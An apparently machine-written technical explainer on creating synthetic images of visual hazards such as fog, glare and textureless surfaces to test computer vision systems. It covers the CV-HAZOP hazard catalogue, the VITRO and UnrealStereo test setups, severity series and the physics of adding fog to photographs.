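# Artificial test images of visual hazards: how they are made and whether they reproduce real failures

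## What is a visual hazard, and why make artificial images of it?

A visual hazard is a condition in a scene, in the air or in the camera that makes a computer vision system lose information, or that engineers have reason to expect will do so. Computer vision systems extract information from images, such as where the pedestrians in a street are or how far away the next car is. Visual hazards include fog, a low sun, a wet road that mirrors headlights, a blank wall, a drop of water on the lens and a sensor that collects too little light at night. Testers need pictures of each hazard, but real pictures of most hazards are scarce, so they make synthetic test images, in which a computer has produced the hazard, for example by drawing the entire scene, painting fog into an existing photograph or generating the picture with a learned model.

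Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from road driving, where the hazards also matter. In March 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, upgraded an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and raises the concern that the system fails in glare and in airborne obscurants such as dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not recognise the impaired visibility, or did not alert the driver to it, until immediately before the crash. The agency still calls the defect alleged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that about 3.2 million vehicles are under investigation.

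### From the light source to the vision model

*CV-HAZOP*, a 2015 risk analysis of computer vision by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, describes how an image is made as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, crosses a medium (usually air), strikes one object or several in turn, and reaches an observer, which turns it into digital data for an algorithm. The paper counts anything that causes a loss of information as a hazard, and a hazard can arise at any of these steps. It classifies each hazard by where the loss first occurs, even if the effect only shows in the algorithm's output.

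A light source may be too bright for the camera, in which case pixels reach their maximum value and the detail in that part of the scene is lost. Droplets and particles in the air absorb and scatter light. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of sensors for railway crossings, gives the main effect of fog as loss of contrast, which makes the edges of objects harder to recognise. Objects can cause problems even in perfect weather. A surface without texture has no features to match between two cameras' images, and a system may confuse identical posts in a row with one another or mistake a large reflecting surface close to the camera for a real scene.

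Hazards can also arise at the windscreen and the lens. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) explains that a drop on the glass acts as a small unwanted lens and blurs part of the image. In that study, droplets on the windscreen strongly degraded the pedestrian classifier's performance. Fog can cause condensation on the lens as well as haze in the air, and hail can damage the lens. Bright light can reflect between the lens elements and project the outline of the aperture into the image, where an algorithm may mistake it for an object.

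The sensor loses information when it turns light into numbers, partly because photons arrive at random. A pixel that collects N photons on average gives counts that scatter by about √N, which is 1 percent of the signal for 10,000 photons and 10 percent for 100 photons, as in the dark. The electronics add more error when they read out the pixel. *Generating Training Data for Denoising Real RGB Images via Camera Pipeline Simulation* (2019) models the photon noise as a Poisson process and the read noise as a Gaussian one, and also models motion blur.

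An image signal processor, in hardware or software, turns the raw readings into a picture. In most colour cameras each pixel sits behind a filter and measures only one colour, and the processor estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. *SoK* (2024), a review of the image pipeline in automated vehicles, notes that this step can introduce artefacts. The processor may also remove noise, balance the colours, compress the range of brightness, sharpen edges and compress the file. Even small settings can matter. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022) reports that the real camera had not balanced its whites, which changed the overall colour so much that the simulation had to reproduce the omission. The picture then goes to the vision model, the last step in the chain, which can lose information through rounding and through gaps in its training.

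The order of the links matters when imitating a hazard. Daytime fog scatters extra light into the lens, the camera may shorten its exposure in response, and the processor then sharpens and compresses a flat, greyish scene. If a tester instead adds fog to a finished photograph, the exposure, noise and sharpening are still those of the clear scene. Even a simulated camera can omit the adjustments a real one would make. The 2019 denoising pipeline, for example, has no automatic exposure or white balance.

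### How a catalogue of hazards comes about

To list hazards systematically, Zendel and colleagues borrowed the hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. Analysts divide a system into locations and describe each location by parameters. They then combine every parameter with a fixed set of short prompts called guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" or "where else", and ask what each combination could mean. For example, if the location is the light source, the parameter is its intensity and the guide word is "more", the combination could mean that the source is brighter than expected and overexposes objects in the scene. CV-HAZOP has seven locations with a total of 52 parameters, and 17 guide words, which gives 884 combinations. Some combinations had no meaning and others had several, and the analysts ended with 947 distinct entries. In a short article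 for the magazine *ERCIM News*, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger say the work took nine experts one year. They hoped that a hundred well-chosen kilometres of test driving could replace a million.

A list that experts draw up through discussion could include hazards that don't cause real failures, so the team checked it on stereo vision, the estimation of distance from two cameras. They outlined hazards in three existing datasets and ran six algorithms on them. The error rate inside the outlines was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate for the whole image, depending on the algorithm and the dataset. This supports the listed hazards that appeared in the datasets but leaves the others untested. The paper calls an entry without a matching image an informal specification for a new test case, but someone still has to turn its wording into image parameters, and creating new test datasets was outside the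 paper's scope.

Other catalogues group hazards differently. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) uses a list of factors that disturb automotive cameras, sorted into five groups that include manufacturing variation, wear and the environment. The list excludes ghost images from reflective surfaces as a corner case, while CV-HAZOP has an entry for mirrored scenes.

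### Why recordings are not enough

The stereo check showed that existing recordings fell far short of the simplest solution, which would be to photograph every hazard. Of the 947 entries, the experts judged 289 relevant to stereo vision. They found 76 of these, about a quarter, in KITTI, a set of street scenes and the richest of the three datasets. Many effects of the air, of the sensor and of several light sources acting together appeared in none of the three.

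Bad-weather datasets have since improved coverage of a few conditions, but these are a small part of a catalogue with hundreds of entries. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) presented 4,006 street images from Switzerland, about a thousand each for fog, night, rain and snow. It also reported that 23 of the 10,000 images with pixel-level labels in BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, show fog. *BTSeg* (2023) used a benchmark compiled by searching four datasets for bad weather, which has 121 images with fog. ACDC remains a standard test, and *ICM*, a method for adapting vision models to bad weather, relied on it in September 2026.

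Recordings also seldom include a measurement of how severe the hazard was. ACDC labels an image "fog" without giving the visibility in metres. It includes only stretches where the condition was intense, so it lacks the mild cases in which a system might begin to fail. Measurements of severity matter for a safety case. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with severity stated in terms such as visibility range or fog density.

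To show what the same scene would have looked like without the hazard, Sakaridis and his co-authors drove each route again in good conditions and matched the frames by GPS. Each pair shows approximately the same view of the same street, but at different times and with different traffic. The camera was also behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, but in front of it for the clear-weather drives. If a detector does worse on the foggy image of such a pair, fog is the likely cause but not the only possible one.

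The last obstacle is labeling the images. Each ACDC image took 3.3 hours to annotate, partly because annotators had to consult the clear-weather image and the original video to decide what the murky regions showed. The whole set took about 13,000 hours. Automatic measurement can fail in the same places as the camera. KITTI's correct distances come from a laser scanner, and reflective, transparent or very dark surfaces also disturb the laser. Correct values exist for 45.7 percent of the pixels evaluated in KITTI overall, but for only 37.4 percent inside the outlined hazards.

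### Five ways to obtain the image

Recording gives an image that is real in every respect, but the tester controls almost nothing in it. Staging puts real water or fog in front of a real camera, on a test track or in a weather chamber. Staged tests can be repeated, but staged weather can differ from natural weather. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that the setting on a rain machine is not enough information, and that testers should compare artificial rain with natural rain by intensity, drop size, drop speed and the distribution of drops in space.

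Rendering computes the whole picture from a modelled scene. *A system for generating complex physically accurate sensor images for automotive applications* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulator in which the user chooses the type of road, the density of traffic and the time of day. The program calculates the light that reaches the sensor, then the sensor's response, and labels every pixel. The user has complete control over the scene, but the image depends entirely on models, and every modelled surface is an approximation. *FogDrive* (2026), a rendered driving dataset with fog at three calibrated densities, comes with a warning to check any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

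Augmentation adds a hazard to an existing photograph and leaves the rest unchanged. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) lists two well-known datasets made this way, Foggy Cityscapes and RainCityscapes, which add fog or rain to clear-weather photographs of cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. The street is real and the labels already exist, but if the added fog hides a pedestrian, the box around that pedestrian may no longer be a fair answer to test against. The method's weakness is that it needs information the photograph lacks, especially the distance to each object, which determines how thick the fog in front of it should be.

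Generation uses a model that has learned from many pictures what snow or night looks like. The model can produce effects whose physics nobody has written down, but it can also change parts of the scene that should have stayed the same. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), about 28 percent of failed snow edits had altered the content of the scene, compared with about 10 percent of failed fog edits. Nearly all the other failed fog edits just looked unrealistic.

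### Scores, pairs and the central question

An invented example illustrates the measures that testers use. A street image shows four pedestrians, A and B close to the camera, C and D far away. The ground truth, or recorded correct answer, is four boxes, one around each person. A detector returns its own boxes, each with a confidence value, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box enough. The tester has the clear photograph, a copy with fog added by computer, and a photograph of the same moment in real fog, which testers rarely have.

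| Pedestrian | Clear image | Artificial fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, near | found | found | found |
| B, near, dark coat | found | found | missed |
| C, far, pale coat | found | missed | found |
| D, far, dark coat | missed | missed | missed |
| Recall | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. It does not account for false alarms, so testers combine it with precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. To obtain the average precision, they go down the list of boxes from the most to the least confident, note the precision each time a new pedestrian turns up, and average these values over all the real pedestrians, counting 0 for each one missed. Suppose there are four pedestrians, A to D. If the order on the clear image is A, B, a false alarm, C, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 0) / 4, or 0.69. If the order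 in artificial fog is A, a false alarm, B, it falls to (1 + 2/3 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.42. Mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for object detectors, is the mean of the average precision over all classes of object, such as pedestrians, cars and bicycles.

The clear photograph and its copy with computed fog are paired images, which show the same scene and differ only in the hazard. The computed fog alone therefore caused the drop from 0.69 to 0.42. Being able to isolate a hazard's effect in this way is the main attraction of artificial images. But suppose the order in real fog is A, a false alarm, C. The score is again 0.42, but the detector has missed a different person. A tester who looked only at the scores would call the artificial fog a perfect substitute for real fog, and an engineer trying to fix the failure would work on detecting distant pedestrians when the real problem was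 detecting a nearby pedestrian in a dark coat.

A system should fail on an artificial hazard image at the same severity, on the same objects and regions, and for the same reasons as on the real hazard. If detection breaks down at a visibility of 80 metres in computed fog, for example, it should break down at about 80 metres on the road. The reasons for a failure are harder to observe. In computed fog, a detector may miss an object because the fog has removed the contrast, or because a wrong distance estimate has left an edge around the object that real fog would not produce.

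Research on training detectors gives some reason to doubt that artificial images reproduce real failures. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) compared detectors trained only on artificial fog with one trained only on clear weather. The clear-weather detector did marginally better on photographs of real fog, and the study lists artefacts from distance estimation and from the simulation as possible causes. This is indirect evidence about testing, because a detector could learn little of use from artificial fog and still miss the same pedestrians in it as in real fog. Only comparing the failures themselves can show whether it does.

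## How does a catalogue entry become a test image?

A catalogue describes hazards only in words, so testers must make artificial images from it before they can compare failures. Each CV-HAZOP entry has a location, a parameter, a guide word, a meaning, a consequence and a short description of an image. The catalogue covers computer vision in general, so experts rewrite it for one task at a time. They reconsider what each entry would mean for the task and skip the many that do not fit. Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, calls this step concretization.

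### One entry, step by step

Zendel, Honauer and colleagues published the list for stereo vision in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017). Entry 125 describes a light source with "more intensity" than expected. The corresponding test image should show a directly lit object that is overexposed in an otherwise correctly exposed scene. The entry doesn't specify the object, the strength of the light or the position of the camera. For a pedestrian detector in a car, one concrete version is a low sun behind a pedestrian on a wet road, with the road as the directly lit object. The numbers below are an invented example.

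The tester begins by naming the physical variable that "more intensity" refers to. Here it has to be the amount of light reaching the sensor from the pedestrian's direction, rather than the sun's brightness. A low sun is weaker than a midday sun because its light has crossed more air, but it is a hazard because it shines towards the camera and wet asphalt reflects it into the lens. The amount of light reaching the sensor from that direction depends on the sun's height and direction, how much direct sunlight gets through the clouds, and how smooth the wet surface is.

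The range of each variable comes from the operational design domain, the conditions under which an automated driving system is meant to work. If the system is meant to drive in daylight, the sun can be at any height that occurs in the region. But a level camera whose view extends 20 degrees above the horizon can capture the sun only when it is below that height.

Next comes a scene in which the hazard matters. A car at 30 km/h needs about 15 metres to stop on a wet road, so the detector must not miss a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. If the camera is 1.4 metres above a mirror-smooth road, the sun's reflection lies at a distance of 1.4 metres divided by the tangent of the sun's height. For a sun at 4 degrees this gives 20 metres, which puts the reflection at the pedestrian's feet. At 10 degrees it is only 8 metres ahead, and the picture contains a low sun that hardly affects the pedestrian. (On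 real asphalt the reflection is a long streak, so the match need not be exact.)

The tester then keeps everything else the same, including the pedestrian's pose and clothes, the traffic, the camera position, and even the random numbers used to generate the sensor noise. Automatic exposure should stay on, because a real camera would respond to the sun.

For the severity series, the direct sunlight rises from 0 to 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of its clear-sky strength. Each step after the first roughly triples the light, because overexposure depends on ratios of brightness. The sun stays at 4 degrees, since moving it would also move the reflection and the shadows. The image with no direct sunlight is the hazard-free twin, and the correct box around the pedestrian is the same in all six images. The last step is to check two of the images. The detector must find the pedestrian in the twin, or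 there is no detection to lose. In the image with the strongest sunlight, the road around the pedestrian must be overexposed, or the image would contain the cause in the entry without its consequence.

Car makers' safety engineers follow a similar route under ISO 21448, the standard for the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). The standard covers systems that work as designed but cannot cope with a situation. Whatever exposes such a weakness is called a triggering condition. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), engineers define the operational design domain, identify triggering conditions, and derive scenarios and then concrete tests from them. To make a test concrete, they too have to turn "low sun" into an angle and a brightness.

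### What a severity series measures

A series of images with increasing hazard strength shows the severity at which a system first fails. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) define an image's first failure coefficient as the lowest hazard strength, between 0 and 1, at which the detector's output differs from its output on the clean image. The detector's score is the average over all images. On 100 images and seven conditions, including fog, snow and sun flare, the detector Faster R-CNN averaged 71.9 percent, and two versions of YOLO, a faster type of detector, averaged about 43 percent.

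These percentages are settings of an image-editing library. Nobody can convert 43 percent fog into metres of visibility, and an average over fog, darkness and flare combines unrelated scales. The score can rank detectors on the same images, but an operator cannot use it to decide when to stop driving. The comparison with the clean output also measures how much the output changes rather than whether it is correct, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in both the clean and the altered image is not counted as failing.

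The search for the threshold can also go wrong. Pettersen and Zhu raised the strength in small steps. A binary search, which starts in the middle and halves the range each time, needs fewer images but assumes that a detector that fails at one strength also fails at every higher one. Suppose a detector fails at 40 percent, recovers from 50 to 70 percent and fails again from 80 percent. A binary search that starts at 50 percent finds no failure there, moves up and returns 80 percent, missing the failure at 40 percent. Pettersen and Zhu say it is unclear whether this assumption holds for detectors.

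Recordings rarely allow such fine steps. *Testing Robustness of Computer Vision Systems* (Murschitz, 2018) describes three severity levels (none, low and high) for WildDash, a set of real driving images chosen with the help of CV-HAZOP.

### VITRO, a toolchain for many entries

The AIT Austrian Institute of Technology, where CV-HAZOP originated, built a toolchain called VITRO to produce such images in bulk. According to Zendel, Herzner and Murschitz, engineers write a domain model that contains the objects that can occur in the application, rules for their size and position, the background, lighting, climate and cameras. They select the catalogue entries that matter for the application and either add them to the model as constraints or check which of the generated scenes contain them. A poster from EMC2, a European research project, lists eight parameters for a light source alone, including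 its position, radiating area, colour spectrum, intensity and beam width.

VITRO chooses parameter values by low-discrepancy sampling, which spreads points so that each region of the parameter space gets a number of them roughly in proportion to its size. For one parameter between 0 and 1, a simple sequence of this kind runs 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8, so the points stay well spread whenever the tester stops. A regular grid would need too many scenes, since ten values for each of six parameters already make a million, and random values leave clusters and gaps.

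Many of the resulting scenes look almost alike. Comparing them pixel by pixel can give misleading results, so VITRO describes each view by properties of its scene, such as how much of an object is visible, and groups similar views. It then renders one or a few representatives of each group and uses the same 3D scene to compute the ground truth, which is the distance and the object at every pixel. A severity series has to skip the grouping because its images are meant to be nearly identical.

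In *An Experience Report on Requirements-Driven Model-Based Synthetic Vision Testing*, Murschitz, Zendel and colleagues used the approach on a prototype designed to detect other aircraft with a camera on a small plane. They took the limits from the system's requirements: an altitude of 200 to 2,000 metres, a speed of 100 to 200 km/h, daylight and no rain. Each scene had up to three flying objects of six types, from an Airbus to a flock of geese, under one of six skies and over one of three landscapes. The program drew a low-discrepancy sample, checked it against the domain's rules and drew again if the scene was impossible.

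In scenes without aircraft, the prototype raised most of its false alarms over cities. It raised fewer of them when the team added atmospheric haze between the camera and the ground, so part of the apparent weakness may have come from images that were too crisp. The prototype also tended to miss slow objects and never detected the geese.

The team made nine such observations and considers eight of them confirmed, but it accepted two kinds of confirmation. One was real footage, such as a clip of a hovering drone that showed the problem with slow objects. Nobody had thought the clip important before the artificial test. The other was an explanation based on how the program works, such as a noise filter that removes anything as small as a goose. Such an explanation makes a real failure plausible but doesn't show that it happens. The footage had no mountains, and the team had to use houses in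 place of cities. The number of failures the test missed remained unknown. Murschitz and colleagues also recommend adjusting artificial images until the system behaves on them as it does on real ones. That is sensible, but the real images used for the adjustment can no longer serve as an independent check.

### UnrealStereo, a test of four hazards

*UnrealStereo* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2016) turns four hazards for stereo vision into settings in a game engine. A stereo algorithm finds the same point in the left and right images and measures its disparity, the horizontal shift in pixels between the two. The distance to the point is the focal length times the gap between the cameras, divided by the disparity. The four hazards are shiny surfaces, which look different from each camera; blank walls, which have nothing to match; glass, which shows two layers at once; and thin objects such as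 fence posts, where the disparity jumps within a few pixels, although many algorithms assume that it changes smoothly.

The team made a television screen shinier by lowering the roughness of its material, made walls look blank by changing the scale of their texture, and varied the opacity of a glass door. In these three scenes, they started from the easiest setting at each of 10 viewpoints and raised the hazard step by step. A fourth scene, for the disparity jumps, contained bamboo, fences and plants. It also had 10 viewpoints, but no severity levels.

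The program also outlined the hazardous regions automatically. Someone marked each object's material once, and the engine then produced the mask for every image, so nobody had to outline regions by hand as in the original CV-HAZOP check. The team still had to correct the ground-truth depth, because the engine's depth data left out transparent objects.

The test covered five algorithms. ELAS matches small patches, while CoR and SPS-St also combine evidence over larger regions. MC-CNN uses a neural network to compare patches, and DispNetC is a network that estimates the disparities directly. The table gives the percentage of pixels with an error above 3 pixels. This is measured inside the hazardous regions for the artificial scenes and over the whole image for KITTI, the set of real street scenes.

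| Algorithm | Shiny screen, medium | Shiny screen, high | Blank walls, medium | Blank walls, high | KITTI, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoR | 16.1 | 27.6 | 20.0 | 79.9 | 4.9 |
| SPS-St | 15.3 | 28.5 | 20.9 | 79.8 | 5.1 |
| ELAS | 39.1 | 64.5 | 47.6 | 79.5 | 9.3 |
| MC-CNN | 45.2 | 59.6 | 39.7 | 89.5 | 4.5 |
| DispNetC | 56.7 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 10.7 |

MC-CNN is the best of the five algorithms on KITTI as a whole, but on the shiniest screen it fails on more than twice as many pixels as CoR. Testing at one level of severity is not enough. On blank walls at the medium level, CoR makes a quarter as many errors as DispNetC, but at the high level they make almost the same number. A tester who used only the high level would conclude that all five algorithms are about equally bad at blank walls.

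To check the results against real images, annotators outlined shiny and textureless regions by hand in KITTI and in Middlebury, a set of real indoor scenes. They outlined transparent regions only in KITTI. The team then correlated the algorithms' endpoint errors (the average error in disparity) on the artificial regions with those on the real ones. On KITTI, the correlation was 0.55 for shiny regions, 0.16 for textureless and 0.75 for transparent. On Middlebury, it was 0.76 for shiny regions and 0.87 for textureless.

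Zhang and colleagues call this a strong correlation, but each figure is calculated from only five points, one for each algorithm. With five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and none of these does. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.76 runs from about −0.4 to 0.98. The 0.87 depends on one algorithm, DispNetC, which had an error of 2.66 pixels on Middlebury's textureless regions, while the other four had errors between 7.95 and 8.12. Without DispNetC, the published errors give a correlation of about −0.1.

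The low value of 0.16 may be due to the level of blankness used. It rises to 0.54 with the medium level instead of the high one, and Zhang and colleagues infer that KITTI's textureless regions resemble their medium level. This is plausible, but they chose the level after seeing the result, and nobody has measured how blank KITTI's walls are. All five correlations are positive, which is mildly encouraging, although the same five algorithms produced them all. The figures are compatible with both good agreement and hardly any. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the algorithms rank in the same order on artificial and real hazards, not that each fails as severely or on the same objects in both.

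### Sampling the range or searching for the worst case

VITRO's samples cover the whole range evenly, which works well for estimating how much of the operational design domain is unsafe but is a slow way to find rare failures. If failures occupy one thousandth of the parameter space, 1,000 random images have a 37 percent chance of missing them all, and it takes about 3,000 images to have a 95 percent chance of hitting at least one.

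A search uses earlier results to choose the next image. In an evolutionary search, the program renders a batch of scenes, scores each by how badly the system does, keeps the scenes where it does worst, mixes and slightly alters their parameters, and renders the next batch. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) applies search to models that describe a car's interior, on the grounds that purely random exploration is inefficient when a scene has many interdependent features. If the score measures only how badly the system does, the search may return many versions of one failure. DESIGNATE, a method described in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025), therefore rewards images that differ from those already found as well as images on which the network does badly.

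The share of failures among the images from a search doesn't measure how often the system fails on the road, because the search selects for failures. A search also finds rendering errors. If a shadow with an impossible edge confuses the detector, the search will move towards images with such shadows. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a test case as critical only if it is critical in two simulators. This removes failures caused by the quirks of a single simulator, but not those caused by a simplification that both share.

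*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) works in the opposite direction, from real failures to parameters. Its method, SEDE, takes real photographs on which a neural network failed and groups them by which neurons contributed to the output. For each group, a search adjusts a simulator's parameters until the rendered images produce a similar pattern in the network. The search first collects varied images of this kind, then images on which the network fails, then closely similar images on which it does not. A rule-learning program compares the last two sets and returns conditions for failure such as "head turned by more than 50.34 degrees".

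The networks in this study estimated the head pose and facial features of people in cars. The rules identified conditions in which accuracy dropped by up to 80 percent, and retraining on images from those conditions raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. Such a rule is in effect a catalogue entry drawn from a real failure, with its numbers already filled in. But it can only contain parameters that the simulator has. If a smear on the lens caused the failures and the simulator has no smears, the method can only attribute them to something else, such as the angle of the head.

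### Combined hazards and entries that resist rendering

A test image can combine hazards, such as low sun on a wet road, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with each hazard added. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* gives each camera disturbance two or three states, for example no, slight or severe scratches on the lens. The group of six disturbances from everyday use has 144 combinations, or 108 without the contradictory ones. The other four groups have 72, 36, 12 and 24. The paper combines disturbances only within a group; combining them across all five groups would give about 80 million combinations.

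Search can explore such a space, but a failure on an image with two hazards does not show whether one of them or the combination caused it. Testing the detector on four versions of the same scene can separate these cases: one with neither hazard, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. If the detector fails only on the version with both, the combination caused the failure.

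Some entries are hard to render because they are vague. Entry 12 describes light sources in a regular pattern and states only that the consequences depend on other parameters. The stereo experts made it specific by placing a row of lamps along an epipolar line, the line on which a stereo algorithm searches for a match, so that the algorithm may confuse one lamp with the next. Generative models accept vague wording. In *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems* (2026), a language model wrote about 10,000 descriptions of faults such as fog, blur and low light, and an image generator applied them to 796 photographs from a small robot, producing about 350,000 images. The language model also set the severity by choosing how far the generator could depart from the original photograph. This setting has no physical unit, and a higher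 value also gives the generator more freedom to change the road and the obstacles.

Relational entries depend on how objects are arranged relative to one another. In entry 6, a lamp and its mirror image are both visible. The critical case for stereo vision is a candle in front of a large mirror, with the flame and its reflection on the same epipolar line. Any renderer that handles mirrors can draw this, but a program that places objects at random will almost never produce it, so the tester has to specify the arrangement as a constraint. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) translates SOTIF triggering conditions such as occlusion, clutter and narrow passages into layouts for the Unity game engine. A file with the coordinates makes each case reproducible. A layout is enough for conditions defined by position, but not for those that depend on the brightness of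 a reflection.

Temporal entries need a model of time within a single exposure. Entry 305 calls for an object that crosses the view fast enough to blur. An object that moves sideways at 10 metres per second covers 10 centimetres during an exposure of 10 milliseconds. At a distance of 20 metres, it blurs across 5 pixels in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The renderer has to compute the scene at several moments and average the results. Entry 341 is harder, because the object must visibly grow or shrink during the exposure. Entry 63 has the guide word "faster" and describes a light source that moves faster than expected, but for stereo vision the experts settled on an image of a long, thin lamp, such as a neon tube, which need not move.

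## How is fog put into an image?

Fog is one of the easier hazards in the catalogue to put into an image, because it needs no special arrangement of objects and testers can state its density in physical units. The most widely used method is a single equation that needs only the fog's density and colour and the distance to whatever each pixel shows. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) still gives this equation as the model for haze in front of ships' cameras.

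### The fog equation

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light out of the camera's line of sight and scatter daylight from the surroundings into it. This added daylight, called airlight, makes distant objects look pale rather than dark.

A thin slice of fog of thickness dx removes a fraction β dx of the light passing through it, where β is the extinction coefficient, in units of "per metre". The slice also adds scattered daylight. If the daylight is the same everywhere, it adds βA dx, where A is the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through. (At that brightness, each slice adds exactly as much as it removes.) The brightness L of the beam therefore changes along its path as

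dL/dx = −βL + βA

An object with a brightness of J in clear air, seen through a distance d of fog, then has the brightness

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

The transmission, t, is the share of the object's own light that reaches the camera. A program applies the equation to each of the three colour values in every pixel.

Testers usually describe fog by its meteorological optical range V, the distance over which a beam falls to 5 percent of its original strength. Setting exp(−βV) to 0.05 gives β = ln 20 / V, or 2.996 / V. Some authors use a threshold of 2 percent instead, which gives β = 3.912 / V. For the same stated visibility, such as 100 metres, the 2 percent threshold gives fog that is 31 percent denser, so a visibility figure is ambiguous without its threshold.

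Suppose the optical range is 100 metres, so β is 0.030 per metre. Then 22 percent of the light from a pedestrian 50 metres away reaches the camera. Under the 2 percent convention, it would be 14 percent. If the fog has the right density but the depth map, which records each pixel's distance, puts the pedestrian at 40 metres instead of 50, it is 30 percent.

Such a depth error can determine whether the pedestrian is visible to a detector. Suppose that, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the pedestrian's dark coat is 0.10, the wall just behind it is 0.30 and the airlight is 0.80.

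| Distance recorded for the pedestrian | Coat in fog | Wall in fog | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.589 | 0.688 | 0.099 |
| 50 m (correct) | 0.643 | 0.688 | 0.045 |
| 60 m | 0.684 | 0.688 | 0.004 |

An error of 10 metres in one direction makes the pedestrian stand out more than twice as clearly as in the correct image, while the same error in the other direction makes the pedestrian almost disappear.

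### Getting the distances

The best-known dataset made with this equation is Foggy Cityscapes. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, created it from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken with a stereo camera. Stereo matching supplies the distances, but it leaves large holes where it finds no match, and some of the distances it returns are wrong.

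Their program repairs the depth map before adding fog. It first compares each pixel with its supposed match in the other camera's image and discards the depth if the colours differ too much. It then divides the photograph into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and treats each patch as a flat surface. If at least 60 percent of a patch has valid depth, the program fits a plane to it. Otherwise, it uses the plane of a nearby patch of similar colour. Finally, a filter smooths the transmission while preserving the edges that appear in the photograph.

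Borrowing a missing distance from pixels of similar colour is a sensible guess in the middle of a road. It is riskier for a person in a dark coat in front of a dark doorway, because the coat may be assigned the doorway's distance and vanish, like the pedestrian in the last row of the table.

The program also has to convert depth into distance. Depth is measured straight ahead, but light from the side of the picture takes a longer, slanted path. At 50 degrees from the centre, a depth of 50 metres corresponds to a path of 78 metres. In fog that lets through 22 percent of an object's light over 50 metres, only 10 percent gets through over 78. Without the conversion, the fog in a wide-angle image is too thin towards the edges.

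Most photographs have no second camera image, so the distance has to be estimated from a single picture. In *Unsupervised Neural Rendering for Image Hazing*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate the transmission directly, assuming that it resembles the photograph in outline and brightness. Viewers comparing outdoor images preferred the results to those of a widely used dataset in 74 percent of cases. The assumption is questionable for testing, because a pale coat and a dark coat at the same distance should get the same amount of fog despite their different brightness. Viewers can't tell from a picture whether they did.

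### Choosing the airlight

A clear photograph has no fog from which to take the colour of the airlight, so the Foggy Cityscapes program takes it from pixels that are bright in all three colours. These pixels usually show the sky, but sometimes they show something else, and a few photographs show no sky.

Daytime fog looks white or grey because its droplets are much larger than the wavelength of visible light and scatter all colours about equally. A program that takes its airlight from a blue sky makes the fog blue, even if it has correctly picked a sky pixel. To avoid this, the pipeline in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* calculates an airlight without a colour cast. Other researchers set the value by hand. Ding, Mota and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*, used 70, 80 and 90 percent of the maximum brightness for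 three datasets.

Sunshine is harder to correct, because the photograph keeps its sharp shadows and strong contrast under the added fog. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore kept only 550 of the 3,475 photographs with detailed labels, choosing those with an overcast sky in which the airlight pixel showed sky. They added fog to another 20,000 photographs without this selection, preferring quantity to realism, so the quality of a Foggy Cityscapes image depends on which part of the dataset it comes from.

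### Blending and noise

The equation describes amounts of light, but the numbers in an ordinary image file are not proportional to light. Cameras apply a gamma curve, which brightens dark tones, before saving the file. Ding and colleagues point out that almost everyone still applies the equation directly to the stored numbers.

In the example above, suppose the stored value is the brightness to the power of 1/2.2, which is a typical curve. If the program converts the photograph back to light, adds the fog and converts the result back to stored values, the coat and the wall differ by about 6 of the 255 brightness levels. If it blends the stored values directly, they differ by 13, which gives the pedestrian about twice the correct contrast, although nothing in the picture looks wrong.

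A tester has to know the camera's response curve to avoid the error. Ding and colleagues measured theirs in a laboratory by photographing a white sheet at 20 levels of brightness and recording the light with a power meter. They had no such measurements for the public datasets in their study, so they blended the stored values for those images, as others usually do.

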